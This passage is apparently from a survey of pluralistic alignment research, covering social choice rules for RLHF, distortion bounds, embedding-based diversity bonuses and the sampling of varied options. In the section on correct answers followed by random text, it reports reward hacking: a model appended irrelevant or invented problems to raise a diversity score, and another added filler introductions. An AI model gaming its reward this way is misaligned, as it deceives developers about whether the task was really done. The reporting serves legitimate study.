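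Proportional sampling also has a history as a voting rule called random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and does what that person likes best. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that this rule is strategyproof in their model of alignment, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The egalitarian rule is not strategyproof. It always gives C when reports are honest, but if secular mourners claimed that C was worth only 0.4 to them, it would give A 23% of the time. Their true utility would rise from 0.70 to 0.77, and the religious group's would fall to 0.54.

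Random dictatorship ignores compromises. Nobody ranks C first, so the groups still get 0.8 and 0.2 when C is added. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of average welfare can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They did not find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or chatbot responses, where the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

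They also prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled data has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each query and copying that person's choice. This is consistent with the collapse described earlier because their version of RLHF leaves out the sharpening that ordinary settings cause. It samples responses at the fitted preference probabilities, as an entropy weight of 1 would.

### Training for the worst-off group

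Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the egalitarian rule to language models. Their algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to its own members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. To train the policy, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour. The objective is

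$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where r_g is the reward model for group g. In the grief example without the penalty, this objective selects the even split if only A and B exist, and C every time if C is available.

The researchers first showed how badly a single pooled reward model can represent a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, the pooled model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 72% and 73% at all the unequal ratios.

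They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. With the pooled reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the minority's win rate was between 45% and 46% on three pairs of conflicting preferences. With MaxMin it was between 56% and 60%, and the majority's win rate was also slightly higher. However, the MaxMin model appears to have been trained on equal amounts of data from each group. Compared with a pooled model that was also trained on equal amounts, MaxMin raised the second group's win rate by 8 percentage points on one pair and 2 to 3 on the others. Much of the benefit in the first comparison may therefore have come from balanced data.

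Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when minority users are rare. MaxMin learns each group's reward model only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is unreliable, and the policy is trained on a poor estimate of what that group wants. Their alternative trains one shared layer on data from all groups to capture traits that matter to all of them, and learns only a small set of weights for each group.

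In the first of two tests, a model continued film reviews for a majority that wanted short text and a minority that also wanted short text but cared most that it was positive. In the second, the model solved school mathematics problems for a majority that wanted brief answers and a minority that wanted long, step-by-step explanations. Both of these groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

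| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, MaxMin's minority score fell steadily as the minority became rarer, and SharedRep was better throughout. Both methods scored well below the 0.808 of a policy trained with the true preferences. On mathematics, SharedRep helped when the minority made up 10% of the data or less, but MaxMin was better at 15% and 20%. Sharing information seems to help most when a group has too little data of its own, and may obscure its preferences once it has enough. Both tests used formulas instead of people, and the researchers gave the algorithms each annotator's group.

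A developer could also collect more data from the groups whose preferences the model predicts worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) takes this approach, using a welfare function to decide how to divide a limited budget for human feedback among types of user.

### Several reward functions without fixed groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid assigning people to groups. They train a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, and require the set to reproduce how opinion splits on every pair of responses:

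$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big] \approx \text{share of people who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2$$

The left-hand side is the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce the three 80/20 splits between A, B and C. Two reward functions can reproduce them exactly, if one with weight 0.8 ranks A, C, B and the other with weight 0.2 ranks B, C, A.

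The data must record how raters split on each pair but need not identify them. The researchers prove that the number of reward functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not the number of people. In practice, they add one function at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the splits on new prompts better than any single function that always sides with the majority. That is a fairly weak baseline, since such a function treats a 51/49 split as unanimous. A Bradley-Terry model, which can predict a near-even split, might have done better.

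What users receive depends on how a model's varied answers are used, as well as on calibration. Halpern and colleagues train one policy for each reward function and describe several ways to use them. Sampling a policy according to its weight gives the two groups of mourners utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as before. Letting users pick a policy gives both groups 1. Merging the policies' answers into one statement would produce something like C, whose utility depends on how good the compromise is.

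The researchers also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree too often with the population and still keep the set fairly well calibrated. This could exclude extreme views, but also an ordinary minority. If the grief prompt were the only prompt, the first reward function would disagree with a random person's choice 20% of the time, and the second, religious one would disagree 80% of the time. A rule that removed any function with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would set the limit at 60% and remove the religious function. Over many prompts, people who differ from the majority on grief would agree with it on other matters, so their reward function would look less extreme.

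### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Every method so far depends on how well comparisons reveal utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) evaluate a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility can be as low as half the best achievable. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, all between 0 and 1. A number η, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose the response they value more.

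Their central example involves a small group with strong preferences, and it fits the grief prompt with different values. Suppose the religious 20% value B at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the secular 80% value B at 0 and every other reply at only 0.1. If η is 5, a religious mourner picks B over another reply 99.3% of the time. A secular mourner, who hardly cares, picks B 37.8% of the time. B's overall share of wins is

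$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

The other replies also tie with each other, so if each comparison comes from a different person, the developer cannot distinguish B from the rest, however much data they collect. Yet always giving B would produce an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other reply. With many replies to choose from, a method that cannot identify B will almost always miss it, and users will then get 40% of the average utility they could have had.

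Gölz and colleagues prove that when η is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 from one comparison per person. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority vote, achieves this limit. The worst-case distortion of standard RLHF is at least about η, and it can grow exponentially with η when the policy must also stay close to a reference model.

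Low distortion does not protect minorities, because it concerns average utility. In the original grief example, A beats every other reply by 80 to 20, so Nash learning always gives A and the religious group gets nothing. Egalitarian aims require even more information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions on the structure of preferences.

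Two papers from October 2026 show how to get past the limit. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) have each person compare the same pair several times. In the example above, religious mourners would pick B nearly every time and secular mourners would waver, which shows that the religious mourners care more. They prove that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options. They also prove that no method can do better. Simply averaging each person's estimated preference takes a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ², because limiting the estimates to the possible range makes strong preferences look weaker.

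The proof treats repeated answers as independent, but someone who remembers their first answer may give it again. Repeated answers are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that a public dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep one comparison per person but let the policy respond differently to different groups. Their algorithm achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08,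 compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore received about 93% of what the best single policy for it would have provided, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

The guarantee for each group depends on how many of its members supply comparisons, so a group with 1% of users needs about twenty times as much total data as one with 20% for the same guarantee. Group membership must also help predict preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that otherwise the algorithm's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a policy that treats everyone alike.

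### Who defines the groups, and who bears the cost

The choice of groups can decide the result. Suppose a developer applied the egalitarian rule to age groups, and 80% of each age group preferred A. Always giving A would give every group an average of 0.8, while C would give 0.7. The rule would choose A, and the age groups would appear to be treated equally, but religious mourners of every age would get nothing. Halpern and colleagues object to fixed groups for related reasons: people's preferences change with context, annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very narrow groups have too little data.

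MaxMin infers the groups from people's choices. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also argues for keeping preferences separate during reward learning, since later corrections cannot recover what averaging has hidden. Its test used controlled data and a fixed set of clusters, so it did not address how clusters should change over time. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose setting a minimum welfare level for each individual instead of using groups, but the developer then needs enough data to estimate each person's preferences.

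Privacy is a harder problem for policies that treat groups differently. To give each mourner the reply they prefer, the model has to know or guess who is religious. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires group membership both in training and in use. They point out that chatbots with user accounts can already draw on custom instructions and stored memories, which makes the method feasible, but users may still not want it. *PAFO* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to a person's past choices and needs no group label when in use, but a history of choices can reveal a person's religion almost as clearly as a label. Halpern and colleagues' approach requires less personal information, because the training data need not identify anyone and users can choose a policy themselves. However, someone who always chooses a familiar perspective may encounter fewer others, which is one reason the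 researchers prefer a small set of policies to a separate one for every user.

The objection about losses to the majority is strongest against the egalitarian rule. Moving from always A to always C lowers each secular mourner's utility by 0.3 and raises each religious mourner's by 0.7, and average utility falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Always C would still be best under this rule if religious mourners were only 1% of users, although the average would then fall from 0.99 to 0.70. The logarithmic function accounts for group size, so with a 1% minority the secular group would get 0.99 and the religious group about 0.02. Some people would consider 0.02 too little.

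*PAFO* aims to avoid the conflict by improving the reward model for underserved users without making it worse for others. This is possible in principle when the system can tell users apart, as in the example where matched replies give both groups a utility of 1. When it can't, requiring a minimum level of welfare allows a policy between the extremes. If the religious group had to receive at least 0.35, the policy with the highest average would split evenly between A and C. The secular group would get 0.85, and the average would be 0.75.

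Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of such minimums for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without them, maximising average welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The minimums prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of this loss was due to a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. The researchers acknowledge that whoever sets the minimum gains considerable power, but leave open who that should be. They add that developers who use pooled RLHF already exercise this power when they decide whose judgements to collect.

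## What diversity scores reward in practice

An entropy bonus counts two phrasings of the same reply as different responses. A distance-based bonus is meant to avoid this by comparing what responses mean, so ten paraphrases of the secular reply A get a small bonus and a mixture of A and the religious reply B gets a larger one. This works only if the distance reflects differences in viewpoint.

### Paying for spread

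For each prompt, the training program samples several responses from the policy. A separate embedding model turns each response into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers), placing texts with similar content close together. The program then gives a bonus for the spread of the vectors. It usually measures how similar two vectors are by c, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

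The simplest bonus is the average distance between pairs of responses. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinant instead. They put the similarities between all the responses in a table, L, whose determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

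The determinant score is 0 for two identical responses and 1 for two responses with a cosine similarity of 0. With more responses, a single pair of duplicates reduces the score to 0. Average distance penalizes repetition less, and it can be high even when the responses contain only two ideas, provided they form two tight clusters far apart.

Chen and colleagues showed the difference by training models to recommend a city to visit and sampling each model 100 times. The model trained for quality alone chose Tokyo 97 times. With a bonus for average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. With the determinant, the model named eleven cities, but 45 of the answers were Budapest.

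The full objective, for k responses to a prompt, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L)\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where α sets the weight of the bonus. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as two responses become identical, which makes training unstable. In practice, the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry of L first. For two responses the determinant is then 4 − c², which ranges only from 3 to 4.

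### Opposed stances can be close together

People who disagree about a topic often use the same vocabulary. The table gives the determinant score, 1 − c², for four pairs of texts, where c is the cosine similarity between the two texts in a pair. The first three cosines were measured with two different embedding models, and the last is illustrative.

| Pair of texts | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
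| Same stance on religion in politics, different words | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Opposite stances on religion in politics, nearly the same words | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| "Climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| One stance, and the same stance followed by irrelevant text | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first two rows come from Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, and the third from *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022). A policy would get a higher diversity reward for paraphrasing an opinion on religion than for giving the opposite opinion, and could get an even higher one for adding a passage about something else. Longer texts can have the same problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that had a harmless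 change of two words.

Blair and colleagues tested this more widely with 875 statements based on what participants wrote on online deliberation platforms. For each statement, GPT-4o wrote one text with the same opinion in different words and another with the opposite opinion in similar words. The best of four embedding models placed the text with the same opinion closer to the original 48.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The model used in the climate example, which Chen and colleagues also tried in their method, did so 8.2% of the time.

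The researchers designed those examples to be difficult. On real statements and votes, the same four models ranked the statement a participant preferred as closer 58% to 65% of the time. Participants also approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Distance is therefore somewhat related to opinion, partly because people who agree tend to use similar words. But training reinforces whatever raises a model's score, and changing the subject may raise it more easily than changing the viewpoint.

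A better embedding can make diversity scores rank opposing opinions above matching ones. When votes on a topic are available, Blair and colleagues keep only the few directions in the vectors that best predict those votes. In the religion example, this lowered the cosine for the opposite stance to −0.74 and raised the cosine for the same stance to 0.99. The determinant score is now higher for the opposite stance (0.45) than for the same stance (0.02).

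The determinant has another flaw here because it squares the cosine. Two perfectly opposed vectors, whose cosine is −1, therefore score 0, the same as two copies of one response. A bonus based on ordinary distance would give the opposed vectors the maximum score. The Gaussian similarity that Chen and colleagues tested as an alternative would give them nearly the maximum, with a determinant of 0.98.

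### Correct answers followed by random text

When Chen and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it exploited their diversity bonus. They first used an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model learned to earn that reward by solving the problem, then add random content to increase its diversity score. For example, after correctly working out that someone had 110 coins, it began a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended.

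The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, to reduce the reward for irrelevant text. The model adapted by adding text that looked related. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to, it answered correctly and then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The hacking did not occur when a reward model scored the entire response, because the extra text then lowered the score. Chen and colleagues used such a model in their main experiments, including those on arithmetic. The table compares their method with training for reward alone and training with an entropy bonus, using language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Quality is the reward-model score for general instructions and the percentage of problems solved for arithmetic.

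| Task and method | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Quality of one response | Best of ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Instructions, determinant | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| Instructions, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Arithmetic, reward only | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Arithmetic, determinant | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Arithmetic, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |

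The determinant increased variety on both tasks with little or no loss in the quality of individual responses. The entropy bonus did slightly better on arithmetic but much worse on instructions. But when the researchers added 0.1 instead of 1 to the diagonal of L, the determinant's variety on the instruction task rose sharply and quality fell by almost half.

In a small human study with 18 prompts, participants rated the determinant-trained model's answers as more diverse on 17 and equally diverse on the remaining one. They judged how varied the answers were, not whether any answer expressed their own views.

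### Clipping, quality tests and multiplication

Developers can stop a model from trading quality for variety by capping the diversity bonus, giving it only to responses that pass a quality test, or multiplying it by a quality score.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two in a method called DIVER. It rewards mathematics solutions for using different wording or different formulas from other solutions to the same problem. The bonus is capped, its weight falls during training, and only correct solutions receive it.

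Limiting the bonus to correct solutions mattered a great deal. When the researchers gave it for all solutions, or only for wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell. A length penalty kept responses short, but accuracy remained poor. Hu and colleagues had proved that, in theory, their bonus would not change which policy was best, but that did not prevent these failures in training.

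A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus and all the safeguards averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when trained with a standard method without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside the training subject, the averages were 58.8% and 55.2%, respectively. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much clipping contributed.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators by generating 24 images for each prompt and comparing each one's score with the group's average. If an image scores above average, GARDO multiplies the difference by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour. Images below average get no credit for being unusual. On a test of whether images match complex descriptions, this step raised the diversity measure from 19.98 to 24.95 and left the task score at 0.95. On a task of writing text in images,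 diversity rose from 19.89 to 21.60.

For open-ended text, the MoDA method in *Forty Shades of Blue* generates six responses to each prompt under numbered roles. It rewards each response for its distance from the nearest other response, but only if a reward model scores its quality above a threshold. The threshold is based on five responses by the original model to the same prompt.

On new chat prompts, the average distance between responses rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, variety hardly increased and quality fell slightly.

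Experiments with other versions of the reward support using the quality test. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most variety, but benchmark performance collapsed when the model used its numbered roles. Adding quality and diversity scores gave modest variety when diversity had a low weight and worse benchmark results when it had a high weight.

A reward model that scores the entire response can still have exploitable biases. The one used for MoDA gave long answers higher scores, and one trained model began adding needless introductions such as "As a model". Removing these introductions raised the trained model's score on a novelty benchmark from 2.74 to 3.30.

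### When the majority sets the quality test

In mathematics, a quality test excludes wrong answers, so no group of users loses anything it should have had. The grief prompt has no correct answer, and a test based on pooled preferences may exclude a response because most people would have chosen something else. The remaining responses would then vary only within what the majority accepts. This argument is based on how the rules work, and its strength depends on the specific rule.

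GARDO's rule is the harshest because it gives no diversity bonus to replies that score below their group's average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences split 80/20 between A and B scores A 1.39 points higher. If all replies of one kind score the same, B is below average in any group that contains both kinds, so it never earns a bonus, however rare it is. The same would happen with a 51/49 split, where the scores differ by only 0.04.

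Under MoDA's rule, a viewpoint usually faces a higher threshold the less often the original model expresses it. The threshold is the lowest of the five reference scores plus a fraction of the gap between their average and their highest. If all five reference replies are secular, B has to score about as well as the weakest of them. If one is religious, the threshold falls much closer to B's level. An original model that gives B 20% of the time will include it among five samples for 67% of such prompts, but one that gives B 1% of the time will do so for only 5%.

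*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses a stricter version when training a model to rewrite examples. It measures diversity only among rewrites that pass a task check, and gives no diversity bonus if fewer than two pass. So a rejected B would get no bonus, and A would get none for differing from it.

Multiplication without a cut-off can be kinder to B. The method that Li and colleagues use multiplies each response's quality by the share of other responses that differ from it. Suppose quality equals the share of people who prefer a reply, and the model gives B with probability b. On average, A earns 0.8b and B earns 0.2(1 − b). If training favours whichever reply earns more, it settles where the two are equal:

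$$0.8\,b = 0.2\,(1-b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = 0.2$$

This is proportional sampling. It requires a classifier that distinguishes A from B but groups paraphrases of A together, and quality scores on exactly this scale.

Another option is to reward a set of responses as a whole. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the success of a set of attempts by the set's diversity, so an unsuccessful attempt can still contribute. With such a reward, B could receive credit as part of a set that does well overall.

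A strict quality test could also help the minority by accident. When the compromise C is available, its score in the earlier fit is about one point below A's and one point above B's. A threshold between C and B would accept A and C, and a bonus for spread would push the policy towards giving both. If the policy split evenly between them, religious mourners would get a utility of 0.35, more than the 0.2 they get from proportional sampling between A and B.

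Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation supports the premise that pooled reward models are inaccurate for minority preferences. But the experiments on DIVER, GARDO and MoDA measured accuracy, image quality, ideas and writing, not how well the outputs served groups with different preferences. A more direct experiment would train the same model twice, once with a pooled quality check and once with a check that accepts a response if any group's own reward model rates it highly. Members of each group would then judge the answers.

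### Scoring popularity and diversity separately

*Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses minority preferences more directly. It aims to make models cover a range of acceptable responses, including ones most people do not prefer. Its method, POPE, uses existing responses and people's votes on them to estimate how good a policy would be, so the developer doesn't need new feedback during training.

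The existing responses came from a different source, so POPE reweights them. If a response has a probability of 0.2 under the policy that produced the data and 0.4 under the new policy, it counts twice. The estimated value of each response a is

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\big(\eta(a) - \log \pi(a)\big)$$

where π₀ is the policy behind the data and η is the human feedback, such as upvotes. The first term in the brackets measures popularity. The second is an entropy bonus. POPE estimates the two parts separately, so a developer can tell whether an improvement came from better-liked responses or from more varied ones.

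How much the bonus helps a minority depends on the scale used to record votes. With ordinary response probabilities, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^η. If A's feedback η is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, B appears 35% of the time. If the same split is recorded as 8 and 2 votes, B appears 0.25% of the time. POPE adjusts probabilities for response length, so its results would differ somewhat, but the scale would still matter.

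In the first test, POPE covered 55.1% of a set of reference answers, compared with 50.3% for the original model and 46.9% for direct preference optimization. GPT-4o wrote the references in five styles (academic, conversational, bullet points, poetic and humorous), so the test measured coverage of styles, not of viewpoints different people hold.

An answer counted as covering a reference if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.8. The opposed statements about climate change have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so a model that gave only one side could get credit for covering both. Another measure, which Huang and colleagues call distributional alignment, is highest when the outputs are equally similar to every reference. It does not compare the outputs with how opinion is divided among people.

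The other tests used reviews of films, music and video games. The helpfulness score measured how closely a model's text resembled people's reviews, giving more weight to reviews with more upvotes. On Amazon film reviews, POPE raised this score from 25.9 to 29.5 for the Phi-3.5 model and made its wording more varied. For Llama 3, the score fell from 29.2 to 25.5, although the paper's text calls this an increase. Across four review datasets, POPE covered more of the human reviews than the two other training methods did.

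These results suggest that POPE can make a model's output resemble a wider range of human writing, but they don't show which users benefit, because the evaluation does not divide users into groups. A review that a fifth of readers love and the rest ignore looks the same as one everybody finds mildly useful if both receive the same number of votes. If the data recorded who cast each vote, a developer could estimate popularity separately for each group and check whether the minority's score rose along with the diversity score.

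## How varied options help when preferences are collected

Entropy bonuses, welfare functions and group reward models all start from choices people have already made, and people can only choose from what a developer shows them. The developer usually samples up to four responses to a prompt from a model and asks someone to pick the best. If they are all versions of the secular reply A, a religious mourner still has to pick one, perhaps the shortest or warmest. In the dataset, that choice looks the same as a secular mourner's.

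Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. No later objective can recover the missing preference. A reward model might still predict a good score for the religious reply B if people had seen religious replies to other prompts, but not if such replies were missing for every prompt.

This is likely when the model already leans towards A. If it gives B 1% of the time, four independent samples will include B only about 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 choices, about 40 would offer B, and religious mourners would make about eight of those.

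### Choices in five countries and answers from 21 models

Zhang and colleagues measured how far models' answers fall short of the range of values people prefer. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a global survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance of differences.

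The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel ideas or writing help. For each prompt, they chose among four responses: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open model. About 70% of the prompts tested the two dimensions above. A traditional or survival response counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices.

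In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The five countries had similar distributions, so a user's country would be a poor predictor of their preferences on these prompts.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer leaned to one side of the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Of the people, 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

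The 41% figure is less precise than it looks. The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, because that answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave that side two of the four options. But people chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so many of them liked what a model would normally write. Leaving these choices out also made an average American's scores depend on only five or six choices, fewer than three per dimension. With so few choices, people's scores would vary widely even if everyone picked at random, whereas each model's score was an average over many more prompts.

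A second measure, coverage, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on people's scores. It is the share of prompts for which at least one of four sampled responses expresses a given value. With ordinary sampling, average coverage across the models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

Raising the temperature did not reliably improve coverage, because differently worded responses can express the same attitude. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" at a temperature of 1, all four samples began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

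### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to be included. Suppose a quarter of all sampled responses are religious. A set of four independent samples includes at least one religious response 68% of the time, because some sets contain several and others contain none. Spreading the same number of religious responses evenly, one per set, would raise that to 100%.

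The researchers used a simple method that requires no training:

1. They asked one model for all four responses at once, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and an instruction to mark where each response begins.
2. The model wrote the responses one after another, so it could take the earlier ones into account and make the next one different.
3. A program split the text at the markers to produce four separate options.

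The prompt did not name any values, but average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values also improved. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now produced four different attitudes, including a defence of taking breaks and a suggestion to try working for five minutes.

Negative correlation alone cannot explain these increases. In the example above, spreading the same responses evenly raises coverage from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46, which is the largest gain possible with four responses. A gain of that size would raise coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%. The prompt must therefore also have led the models to write many more traditional responses, which they were able to write but seldom did by default.

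### Learning each value from different sets of options

To test whether wider coverage improves learning, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. They compared three sources of options: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed it. This simulated a population in which everyone wanted the same value.

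The researchers then applied four alignment methods to two Llama models. Prompting showed the model ten examples of preferred responses without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the preferred responses. The other two methods added either DPO or GRPO after fine-tuning. GRPO rewards responses that score above the average of a group of samples. GPT-4o then judged whether the adapted or the original model expressed the value more strongly. A win rate of 50% means no overall change.

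The table covers the 8-billion-parameter model. The first number in each cell is the win rate with responses from 21 models, and the second is the win rate with negatively correlated samples.

| Value | Prompting | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50% → 54% | 50% → 57% | 53% → 70% | 50% → 64% |
| Traditional | 51% → 53% | 56% → 70% | 56% → 81% | 58% → 83% |
| Self-expression | 55% → 77% | 52% → 77% | 63% → 96% | 54% → 88% |
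| Survival | 49% → 43% | 61% → 74% | 62% → 81% | 65% → 80% |

Negatively correlated samples gave a higher win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons across both model sizes. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where it moved in the wrong direction. A single model asked for diverse values was therefore a better source of options than 21 models sampled independently. Training depends on a contrast between preferred and rejected responses, so the varied options made even the self-expression values that models already favour easier to learn.

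The GRPO results exaggerate the difference for the smaller model. The penalty for departing from the reference model was four times as strong with the 21-model responses, which limited how far the model could move towards the target value. The penalty was raised because some models trained on those responses with weaker penalties began answering "no" to almost everything. DPO used the same penalty with both datasets for this model, so its results are a fairer comparison.

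GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results. Its labels matched the researchers' on 86% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Its errors matter less for comparing the three datasets, since it labelled all of them, but a trained model may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional.

The two dimensions are also broad. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence that negatively correlated sampling helps "comparatively weaker" than their evidence that ordinary sampling fails, because they did not test many other kinds of preference. The win rates don't measure satisfaction either. A traditional win rate of 81% means GPT-4o usually rated the trained model's answers as more traditional, but a religious mourner might still find them preachy or impersonal.

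### Making use of the preferences

Better options do not prevent preference collapse. Ordinary training on the pooled choices can still almost eliminate B, even if every mourner sees both A and B and the dataset records the 80/20 split accurately. The experiments avoided this because every label in a training set favoured the same value. With real users, a developer would need another step, such as learning a separate reward for each group.

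Zhang and colleagues designed their public dataset, Community Alignment, to support such methods. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated responses and a default one. The dataset links each person's comparisons (a median of 67). At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. If a fifth of people prefer B, a group of ten annotators will include at least one of them 89% of the time, but ten choices give only a rough estimate of the minority's size.

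The annotators were not fully representative. The instructions were in English, which made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the United States, and people over 55 often struggled with the software. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance it by education.

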